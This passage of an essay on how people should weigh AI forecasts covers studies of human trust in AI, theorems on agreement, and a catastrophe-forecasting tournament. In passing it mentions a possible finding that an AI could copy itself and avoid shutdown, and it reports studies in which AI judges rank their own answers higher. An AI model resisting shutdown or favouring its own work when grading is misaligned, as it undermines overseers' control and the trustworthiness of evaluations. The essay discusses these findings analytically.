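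For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. This is often reasonable, since a model's knowledge of a sitcom is little evidence of its skill at arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues used the responses to train a program that predicts when people will revise. For random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

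It can be reasonable to react more strongly to a wrong answer than to a right one. Suppose the importer thinks an AI is either 95% or 70% reliable. A right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 95% by about 1.4, while a wrong answer divides them by six. She should still avoid treating one error as decisive, or holding the AI to a stricter standard than people doing the same job.

A perfect score can persuade people more than it should. In 2012 the statistician Nate Silver's model picked the winner of the presidential election in all 50 US states, and many journalists hailed it as a triumph for statistical prediction. But state results rise and fall together, so the 50 correct picks were much weaker evidence than 50 independent successes would have been. Dietvorst and colleagues doubted that the enthusiasm would extend to models that people had seen make mistakes.

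Uneven ability causes more trouble, because a success on one question can make people too confident about another. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that calculated an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. They also show that a better model can produce worse results when people choose what to ask it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users realise this. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is usually easier. Its users assume it can do all mathematics, give it single-variable problems, and get more wrong answers than the first model's users.

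Of the eight models that Vafa and colleagues compared, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much as a right one. The second result is suggestive at most, because GPT-4 scored 0.379 against the best model's 0.392, and the scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and used predictions of people's beliefs rather than measurements. All eight models are also now old.

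In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people make such errors because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They tested ChatGPT on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it did no better on problems people found easy than on those they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on the hard ones. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate of the AI's chance of success by about three points. They also lost more confidence in the AI when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

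In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the researchers gave the AI a name and made it appear to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When they presented it as an impersonal black box, 15% ended up choosing it for everything and 73% found the best policy.

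Giving every problem to the AI was a fairly small mistake. On ten problems of each type, the AI alone would get 13.2 right on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 for people alone. Someone could also easily make this mistake without any bias. If they divided the 30 easy problems equally between people and the AI, their estimate of people's 12-point lead would have a standard error of about 16 points, so the AI would often appear to be ahead. But luck affected both groups alike, so it is less likely to explain why the human-like presentation led to worse choices.

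Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 parents and expectant parents mistakes made by a real parenting chatbot. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is unhelpful but understandable, while an answer about baby food is bizarre. Parents rated the two types of mistake as equally unhelpful, but those who saw the bizarre ones lost much more trust. Afterwards, 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. The chatbot was accurate overall, so the strangeness of its mistakes was a poor guide to how often it made them.

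### Long and confident answers

People can also judge a language model's answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three models. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability, normally hidden from users, that the model had assigned to the answer.

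Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models assigned the higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People reading the models' explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

The researchers then varied the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure", so they understood the wording. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% at this with long explanations and 57% when shown only the answer and the model's confidence. An importer who judges an AI by how thorough it sounds may therefore come to trust it heavily without learning how often it is right.

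Matching the wording of an explanation to the model's own probability partly helped. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the explanation was hesitant when the probability was low and confident when it was high. In those cases, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is uncertain is useful only to someone with a better source. The importer could check the polls or call her freight agent, so she might benefit more than these participants did.

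### Which displays help?

Better information about an AI doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which radiologists gave high-quality AI predictions the wrong weight, and so were no more accurate with the predictions than without them.

Several sensible-sounding displays have had disappointing results:

- **Explaining the accuracy figure.** He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made a system's stated accuracy easier to understand. But this didn't necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it.
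- **Showing confidence in each prediction.** Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's displayed confidence changed how accurate people thought it was. However, its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it.
- **Showing how the model works.** Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people could better anticipate the predictions of a simple model when they could see its workings. They didn't follow it more closely, though, and they were worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

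Giving people some control over a model is a better way to get them to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could slightly adjust its forecasts. This should improve their results when the model forecasts better than they do and their adjustments are small, but it doesn't help them recognise a model that isn't worth using.

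A plain, impersonal presentation has the most direct evidence that it improves decisions, but that evidence comes from a single delegation experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, with 117 people and an early chatbot. Showing the AI's total score next to the user's own also looks promising, since Yin and colleagues' participants seem to have used that comparison sensibly. It would correct the lopsided view of people who see only the model's mistakes.

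The importer would probably benefit most from a separate score for each type of question, since her system is better at economic data than at elections. None of these experiments gave people such scores. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants came closest because they could see each problem's type, but they had to keep their own tally from very few cases. Reliably detecting the 12-point gap on easy problems would take about 220 results each for people and the AI. A supplier could collect that many, but a single user usually couldn't.

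Even then, some users might not believe the table. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still did after seeing evidence that they weren't.

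## Can a record settle disagreements among people who already trust the method?

The tile importer and her accountant agree that scored forecasts are the right evidence about a forecaster, but they can still disagree over which of two AI systems is better at forecasting elections. They may also agree that one system is excellent at elections but disagree over whether that matters for a 25-year port lease. Or two systems with equally good records may give Smith an 11% and a 4% chance, on either side of the importer's 8% break-even point.

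If a record is long enough and both systems answered the same questions, it can usually settle which is better at predicting elections. The Metaculus contests settled a similar comparison in 2025, when the professionals were clearly ahead of the bots. Such results can also change minds, as they did for Telling the Future's writer, who had doubted that AI could compete. The ForecastBench dispute has been harder to settle, partly because the people and the AI systems answered different questions.

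### Opinions that merge

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about why shared results bring people's forecasts closer together. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) states it clearly. Suppose the importer and her accountant each assign a probability to every possible sequence of future results, then see the same results and update by Bayes' rule. If the accountant doesn't rule out anything the importer thinks possible, she should expect his forecasts of everything still to come to get as close to hers as she likes. The importer and her sceptical partner converged in this way as they inspected more pallets.

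To converge, people have to leave some room for being wrong about the system's long-run accuracy, even if they agree on which records are possible. Suppose the importer is certain that the inspection system gets 90% of pallets right in the long run, and the accountant is certain that it gets 80% right. Neither rules out any record they could see, since luck could produce any run of results at either rate. But each rules out the other's long-run rate, so they'll be as far apart after a million pallets as they were at the start.

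Pomatto and colleagues also link merging to the problem of ignorant experts who pass tests. In their setting, experts must announce a complete opinion about the future at the start. If any coherent opinion is allowed, an ignorant expert can pass any test that an honest expert would probably pass. If only opinions of the kind that merge are allowed, some test can expose any ignorant expert, whatever the expert's strategy, after some finite run of results.

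The theorem sets no time limit, though, and many models can fit the same past. Suppose sales of a new kind of tile have doubled every year. In one model the doubling continues, and in another sales level off at 1,000 times their starting level. The first model predicts that sales after five years will be 32 times the starting level, and the second predicts 31 times, so ordinary ups and downs in sales would hide the difference. For sales after 15 years, the predictions are 32,768 and 970 times. Results will eventually show which model is right, but the importer has to sign a lease long before then. If the models disagreed about a catastrophe, people might not learn which was right until the catastrophe happened.

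### Agreeing by exchanging forecasts

People can also move towards agreement before the results arrive by telling each other their forecasts. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same correct prior must have equal probabilities if each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This holds even if they have seen different evidence.

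An example from Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, shows how this can work. Three coins affect the chance that the answer to a question is yes. The chance starts at 50% and changes as follows:

- It rises by 20 points if the first coin is heads and falls by 20 if it is tails.
- It rises by 15 points if the first two coins match and falls by 15 if they don't.
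- It rises by ten points if the number of tails is even and falls by ten if it is odd.

Alice sees the first and third coins, and Bob sees the second. The coins land heads, tails, heads. Alice can't use the third coin yet, so she says 70%. Bob infers that the first coin was heads, and he knows the second was tails, so he says 55%. Alice infers from the drop that Bob's coin was tails, so she says 45%, the right figure given all three coins. If they had exchanged only "yes" or "no", both would have kept saying "yes", although "no" was more likely. Exchanging only these answers leads to the worse choice in a quarter of cases. The importer should therefore ask her advisers for probabilities, not just whether to order early.

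People can agree without having combined what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two coin flips and estimate the probability that the two match. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, though together they could have known the answer for certain. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies when people who agree have in fact combined their information.

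Real people and AI systems don't share a correct prior. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace that assumption with a form of calibration. Each day a person and a model see different information about a new question and take turns stating a probability until they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Then they learn the outcome. Each side has to be calibrated given what the other has just said. For example, if the model often says 30% straight after the person says 50%, the event should happen on 30% of those occasions. On all but a share $\delta$ of days, they will then agree after at most

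$$K = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds. The reason is that a calibrated reply that differs from the previous forecast by at least $\varepsilon$ improves the average Brier score by at least $\varepsilon^2$. If a share $\delta$ of days were still unresolved after $K$ rounds, the average over all days would have improved by at least $\delta K\varepsilon^2$. A Brier score can't improve by more than 1, which gives the limit. The same argument shows that the conversation makes the forecasts more accurate.

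The limit is generous, at 4,000 rounds for agreement within five percentage points on 90% of days. It falls to 200 if the two sides need only agree on what to do, to within 5% of the most that could be at stake. Calibration is the more serious obstacle, because nobody can check it without many resolved questions of the same kind. The importer can check a system's calibration on elections, but not on the state of ports in 2050.

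Language models can fail this condition even when outcomes are plentiful. Shi and colleagues gave pairs of AI agents different halves of a maze and had them take turns suggesting the next move. For three of the four models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging suggested moves. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct the probabilities, and success at least doubled for every model. Part of that gain was easy to get because the right move was down or right 97% of the time. For one model, a crude rule against going up or left did about as well as the trained program.

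Even when agents shared their full responses, including their reasoning, they solved almost no mazes, though one of the models solved over 85% when it could see the whole map. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that language models drift towards whatever the previous speaker said. If two AIs agree after a long discussion, one may have adopted the other's view, so the importer should collect their forecasts separately before they talk.

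### Equal records, different forecasts

Two systems can have the same average Brier score and still make different predictions about Smith. Their scores on the questions where they disagreed may show which one to correct. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) turns this idea into a procedure, and *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes it step by step.

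Suppose the importer finds 200 resolved questions on which system A's forecasts were well above system B's. A's forecasts averaged 30%, B's averaged 10%, and 12% of the events happened. A was 18 points too high on average, so lowering its forecasts on these questions by 18 points improves its Brier score on them by $0.18^2$, or about 0.03. She then looks for another group of questions on which the two systems differ, and corrects whichever system is further off. Every correction makes one system more accurate, so the process has to end, and by then the systems rarely differ by much. Frequent disagreement between two equally accurate forecasters is therefore a sign that a better forecaster is possible.

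Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein stress that their procedure guarantees agreement but doesn't guarantee truth. If it rains on half of all days with no visible pattern, the data can't show whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether each day's weather was already certain. The procedure also needs questions similar to the new one whose answers are already known. Two systems could agree on every kind of question they've been scored on and still disagree about the port lease, like the two models of tile sales.

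If the systems are equally good on questions like Smith's election, their scores give the importer no reason to prefer either. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) argues that a person should give the conclusions of an equally good judge the same weight as her own. Otherwise, he argues, she could decide she was the better judge merely by counting each disagreement as the other's mistake, which is absurd. Similarly, an importer who always sided with system A, and counted B's disagreement as evidence against B, would be treating A as more accurate when their records don't show that it is.

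Giving the forecasts equal weight doesn't always mean averaging them. The average of 11% and 4% is 7.5%, just below her break-even point, which is sensible if both systems used the same polls. But if each system used separate evidence against Smith, the combined forecast should be lower than either, and waiting is clearly the better choice. She would learn more by finding out what evidence each forecast used than by studying the scores further.

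### Asking an AI whether to trust it

A system's own assurance that the port lease falls within its range would be weak evidence, though the accountant might suggest asking for it. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), which considers systematic ways of turning evidence into degrees of belief. He calls such a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Nobody can stably trust a method that fails this test, because anyone who trusted it should accept its estimate that a rival is more accurate and switch to that rival. But a method can pass easily, as in Lewis's borrowed example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

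Because the Brier score is proper, a forecaster that reports its actual probability for a single question will expect its own forecast to score best. By its own probability, the system that gives Smith 11% has a better expected score than the one that gives 4%, by $0.07^2$, or 0.0049 points, and the second system has the same advantage by its own probability. Asking each system which forecast is better therefore doesn't help the importer choose between them.

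Lewis also found that a preference for immodest methods can lead to a terrible choice. He studied a family of methods that add imaginary cases to the real ones, as the importer's uniform prior added one right pallet and one wrong one. Under the measure of accuracy he used, exactly one method in the family rates itself best on any given evidence. When every case so far has turned out the same way, that method is the one that adds no imaginary cases, and after a single correct pallet it would make the importer certain that the next one will be correct too. Lewis took this as a reason to reconsider his assumptions, including the measure of accuracy. Under a later version of the measure, every method in the family rates itself best, so immodesty is no basis for choosing among them.

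Elga concludes that a method can't coherently recommend a competing method over itself. Littlejohn (2019), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, quotes his example of a magazine that tells readers to buy only toaster X, and also to trust a rival magazine that tells them to buy only toaster Y, so that no reader can follow all of its advice.

Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, applies this to the rule that people should move towards the view of a trusted adviser who disagrees with them. If the adviser rejects the rule, people who follow it must move towards rejecting it too. Elga's solution is to move towards advisers' views on many subjects, but not on how to handle disagreement. Littlejohn replies that people can follow a rule while doubting it, so the rule doesn't require anything impossible. On that view, the importer can keep weighting her advisers by their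 records even if she isn't sure that this is the best policy.

If a trusted AI tells a user to trust it, she learns almost nothing, since a bad system would probably say the same. Advice not to trust it is more useful. If the AI gives Smith an 11% chance of winning but says a rival system's 4% is more accurate, she shouldn't act on the 11%. An AI can coherently recommend a system that has seen newer polls, because that system has more evidence. She can also ask for claims she can score. For each of 100 questions, she could ask for the probability that the AI's forecast will be closer to the result than the polling average, then check whether those probabilities are calibrated.

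### A tournament about catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the largest test of whether people who accept scoring will converge on unfamiliar questions. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts on subjects such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, then exchanged arguments. The institute offered them money for persuading others.

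According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The institute wrote that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

They had all volunteered to be scored, so their failure to converge wasn't a rejection of forecasting. But the tournament was a weak test of what discussion can achieve. In comments on the announcement, participants described written exchanges with near-strangers and waits of more than a week for a reply. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

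By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about long-run risk.

This result means the 2025 scores can't be used to decide whose estimate for 2100 to believe, but accuracy and long-run judgement may still be related. With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, and luck has a large effect on a score from 38 questions. If lasting skill accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.16. Superforecasters and experts were also almost equally accurate, so there was little difference in skill from which to detect a relationship.

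The choice of questions matters too. The institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

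These four results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65 if they were independent, but AI abilities advance together, so the true factor could be as low as three or four. The experts did worse on some climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50.

People who accept the same scores can still disagree about which group to trust on AI risk, because the scores can't show which questions to count. Someone who thinks only the AI questions are relevant has a reason to favour the experts, who were also more worried about AI risk, while someone who counts all 38 questions has no reason to favour either group.

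### Searching for a decisive question

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive project with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. It asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion didn't account for all of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the growing public and political attention to AI risk as the reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the remaining gap.

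The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

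Questions that do much better are hard to find. If a sceptic's estimate is 0.12% and an event would raise it to 10%, she can't consistently give that event more than a 1.2% chance. A question can therefore change her mind that much only through an answer she thinks very unlikely.

A simple model shows how much evidence the two sides would need. Suppose they agree that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if a certain theory about AI is true and zero otherwise. A concerned forecaster gives the theory a 50% chance and a sceptic gives it 0.3%, so they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, the study's final figures. Both then see the same evidence.

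| How much likelier the evidence is if the theory is true | Concerned forecaster's risk | Sceptic's risk | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth as likely | 0.4% | 0.001% | 0.4 |
| One tenth as likely | 3.6% | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| Equally likely | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 10 times | 36% | 1.2% | 35 |
| 100 times | 40% | 9% | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 40% | 30% | 10 |

Evidence against the theory quickly brings the two people's estimates closer together. Evidence for it raises both estimates but at first drives them further apart, although neither person is being stubborn. Years of good forecasts about elections and prices would leave both estimates unchanged if the theory has no bearing on those subjects.

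The same problem limits what anyone can learn from the experts' better record on AI progress. Both groups in the 2023 project already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. They disagreed more about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

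The two groups disagreed partly about how to forecast. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species led to the extinction of others. Someone can fully accept Brier scores and still not know which starting point suits an event without a close precedent.

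### The treaty forecast

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, faced the question of range when he set aside forecasts from two AI systems that put the chance of the US–China treaty his movement was promoting at 1% and 2.2%.

He had some grounds for this. He argued that there is less evidence about how such systems perform on long-term, society-wide or very strange events. He also pointed out that AI experts had sometimes outperformed superforecasters on the future of AI, and the results of the 2022 tournament support that. But a treaty depends at least as much on two governments as on the technology, and people who predict AI progress well don't necessarily predict politics well, as Daniel Kokotajlo's mixed record showed.

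In the same Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander asked both systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Alexander took the close agreement as a good sign. But the question runs for 14 years and depends on an unprecedented project, so by his own standard it should be outside the systems' range too. The two systems also agreed fairly closely about the treaty.

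Setting a forecast aside is reasonable if the reason doesn't depend on what the forecast said. Alexander could ask whether he would also have ignored a forecast of 60%. If he would have quoted that one to donors, he is objecting to the number rather than the question. Someone who keeps only the forecasts that fit what they already think can't learn anything from a forecaster.

He could make this testable by writing down a rule for the range before seeing any forecasts, such as "events within two years that have at least 20 past parallels". Someone else could then use the rule to sort a few hundred questions. Once the questions resolve, he could compare the systems' lead over a simple baseline inside and outside the range. If the true lead outside were 0.03 Brier points, he would need about 220 questions outside the range to detect it reliably. If he saw no sign of a lead after that many,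 he would have a good reason to ignore the next forecast outside the range. The test would still cover only unusual questions that resolve soon.

Doubt about the range is also a reason to give a forecast less weight, but not necessarily to ignore it. Suppose Alexander had given the treaty a 10% chance and thought the systems were equally likely to be reliable or useless on this question. If he would adopt about 1.5% in the first case and keep his 10% in the second, his new estimate should be a little under 6%. Even a 1% chance wouldn't prove that the campaign was a mistake, because that depends on how much good the treaty would do and how much the campaign raises its chances, and he hadn't asked the systems about either.

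### Markets as arbiters

Alexander expects AI forecasters to disagree sometimes, perhaps because a company or a government has biased one of them. He proposes using prediction markets to settle these disagreements. People could follow whichever AI wins money from the others, or ignore the individual AIs and use the market price.

On questions that resolve soon, this should work well, because a market is a way of keeping a track record in money. Suppose two AI traders have £1,000 each, and one gives Smith a 60% chance while the other gives her 20%. If both bet to maximise the long-run growth of their money, the price settles at 40%. If Smith wins, the first trader ends up with £1,500 and the second with £500. The first then has three times as much influence on the next price as the second, the same change the log-score rule would have made to their weights. Real markets follow this rule less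 closely, because a rich newcomer can move the price without having any record. And if the AIs base their forecasts on the price, as many do on ForecastBench, a hundred of them may add little information to it.

Markets work much less well over long periods. Suppose a market puts the chance of halving colds by 2040 at 10%, and a trader is confident that it is 7%. A contract that pays £1 if colds don't halve is worth 93p to her, and she can buy it for 90p. Her expected gain is about 3% over 14 years, while a savings account paying 4% a year would earn 73%. Unless the exchange pays interest on her stake, she has no reason to correct the price. A market on human extinction is worse still, because nobody could collect the winnings.

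Alexander's own example of a disagreement is also hard to turn into a bet. One AI thinks JD Vance would be a great president and another thinks he would be a bad one. A market can pay out on growth or unemployment, but not on whether a president was great. It also can't compare his presidency with the one voters turned down. In the same essay, Alexander warns that markets can't properly express questions about what a choice would cause. He suggests asking an AI those questions directly, but accepts that there is no watertight way to grade the answer. If two AIs gave different answers, a market couldn't determine which was right.

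## Can a record persuade someone who distrusts the method?

The tile importer's business partner distrusts AI forecasting. Before seeing any results, he thinks there is a 5% chance that the supplier's system is reliable, a 20% chance that the supplier has rigged the record or picked out the successes, and a 75% chance that the system is only guessing. The supplier then shows him a list of yes-or-no predictions, all correct.

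To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a reliable system is always right and that a rigged record always looks perfect. A guesser gets ten in a row right only about once in 1,000, so ten correct predictions nearly rule out guessing. But a reliable system and a rigged record are equally likely to produce this list, so the odds of reliability to rigging stay at 5 to 20. The partner's confidence in the system rises to 20% and stays there, even if the supplier shows him another 10,000 correct predictions.

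| Correct predictions in a row | Confidence if he starts with a 20% chance of rigging | If he starts with a 1% chance of rigging | If he starts with 20%, and a reliable system is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 18% | 56% | 12% |
| 10 | 20% | 82% | 8% |
| 20 | 20% | 83% | 3% |

If better test conditions had convinced him that the chance of rigging was only 1%, the same list would raise his confidence to 83%. The supplier should therefore make the record harder to fake rather than longer.

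In the last column, a perfect record eventually becomes less persuasive as it gets longer. A system that is right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right, so a perfect list starts to look suspicious. Two mistakes in 20 would be far more convincing, although a supplier who knew this could fake the mistakes too.

In a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003) called *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses a report that Gloria Stewart correctly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards, when luck would give about 7,420. Her score was 25.8 standard deviations above that, so luck can't explain it. Jaynes still didn't believe in telepathy, because he could think of many kinds of error and deceit, each of which he considered more likely. A higher score would only have strengthened his belief in deceit. To persuade him, believers in telepathy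 would have to make error and deceit together seem less likely to him than telepathy.

Such doubt can be reasonable and still mistaken. Jaynes notes that educated people in eighteenth-century France dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky until scientists studied fragments of a meteorite that fell at L'Aigle in 1803.

As with evidence about AI catastrophe, the same record can make two reasonable people disagree more. In another passage from the book, which Stults (2009) reproduces in *Converging and diverging views*, Jaynes explains that people usually receive a claim that something happened, not the fact itself. Suppose the importer starts with a 50% chance that the system is reliable and a 1% chance that the record is rigged. The perfect list raises her estimate that the system is reliable to 98% and raises her partner's from 5% to 20%, so the gap grows from 45 points to 78.

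One reader of Stults's post objected that hearing a claim should never make it less believable, since people are at least slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true. This holds in the table's first case, where the partner's confidence rises, but not in the last, where a rigged record is more likely to be perfect than an honest one.

Having more people vouch for the record doesn't necessarily help. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers a police identity parade where witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of parades, something like the suspect's clothing leads 90% of witnesses to pick him whether he is guilty or not. If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, three unanimous witnesses raise it to about 94%, but ten raise it to only about 59%, because such strong agreement suggests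 an unfair parade.

### When an AI keeps the score

The partner needs someone he trusts to check the record, but the checker may itself be an AI. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and later looked up the answers. The researchers work at FutureSearch, one of the two companies whose systems Scott Alexander consulted about the treaty. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave an extra opinion when they disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster tested, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

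A human expert checked 100 of the resolutions and found four errors. Errors at that rate could matter if they favoured Gemini. Suppose that on 4% of the questions, Gemini gave an event an 80% chance, GPT-5 gave it 60%, and the event didn't happen but the resolvers recorded that it had. Those errors would improve Gemini's average score relative to GPT-5's by 0.016, slightly more than the gap between them. There is no sign that this happened. Two of the four errors were questions the resolvers should have cancelled, and of the other two, one was a wrong "yes" and one was a wrong "no".

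AI judges favour their own work when grading is more subjective. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. All eight showed this bias, and giving them a list of grading criteria did not remove it. Using a different model from the same company as the judge may not solve the problem, because *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families. Deciding whether a central bank cut interest rates leaves less room for favouritism than grading medical advice, but some forecasting questions have disputed answers.

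The philosopher William Alston studied a more general version of this problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He considers how to check someone's claim that there is a goldfinch outside the window. He could look for himself, but then he would be using eyesight to test eyesight. A photograph wouldn't avoid the problem, because someone would have to look at it. He calls a source of belief basic if every good argument for its reliability relies on that source, and he thinks perception, memory and reasoning are probably all basic.

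The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel to show what seems wrong with such checks. Roxanne wants to know whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and so counts the reading as correct. She would get the same perfect record from a gauge stuck on "full".

Philosophers have replied to the problem in several ways:

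- **Accept some circularity.** Alston argues that if a source really is reliable, beliefs based on it can be justified, including beliefs about its own record. But he admits that the same defence is available to a crystal ball, so it doesn't help anyone choose which sources to trust.
- **Demand an independent check first.** This rules out Roxanne's method. For basic sources, however, it seems to make knowledge impossible, because people eventually run out of other sources to check with.
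- **Take basic sources for granted.** Crispin Wright, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, argues that people are entitled to do this because they couldn't investigate anything otherwise. Critics answer that this shows only that trusting those sources is practical, not that they are reliable.
- **Ask whether the check could have failed.** Roxanne would have believed in her gauge even if it was broken. Alvin Goldman points out that random faults in eyesight would produce contradictions that people would notice, but consistent faults might not.

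Circular arguments also fail to persuade. Someone who doubts the gauge will doubt every entry in Roxanne's record. Similarly, the partner has no reason to accept an AI's forecasting score if he doubts the AI that calculated it.

AI isn't a basic source on most questions. The partner can read the election result in a newspaper, so he can demand an independent check without giving up much. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, but checking 100 would take about 22. The partner could choose the 100 at random after the AI had given its final answers.

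Comparing the three copies of Gemini can reveal random mistakes, since they failed to agree on 131 questions, but not mistakes they all tend to make. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents tended to accept search-result snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed those sources. They also found that the agents would not have cancelled any questions, while Claude identified all five that the system did cancel. Following Goldman's distinction, a tester could therefore also give an AI resolver questions on which its own forecast was badly wrong and see whether it records the failure.

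Independent checks are harder on questions people can't answer themselves. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that if developers use AI judgements to build better AI advisers, small errors in the first judge may grow as the process repeats. It describes this as less of a problem for forecasting, where outcomes eventually provide a check, than for philosophy or forecasts about the distant future.

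### Reasons as well as results

Even someone who accepts that an AI is accurate may object to a government using it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in their essay on extinction risk, first published in 2024 and reposted in October 2026. Unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, a government that acts on a forecast has to justify its action to the public, and AI as Normal Technology argues that it can do so only if the forecaster explains the forecast. The essay says the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

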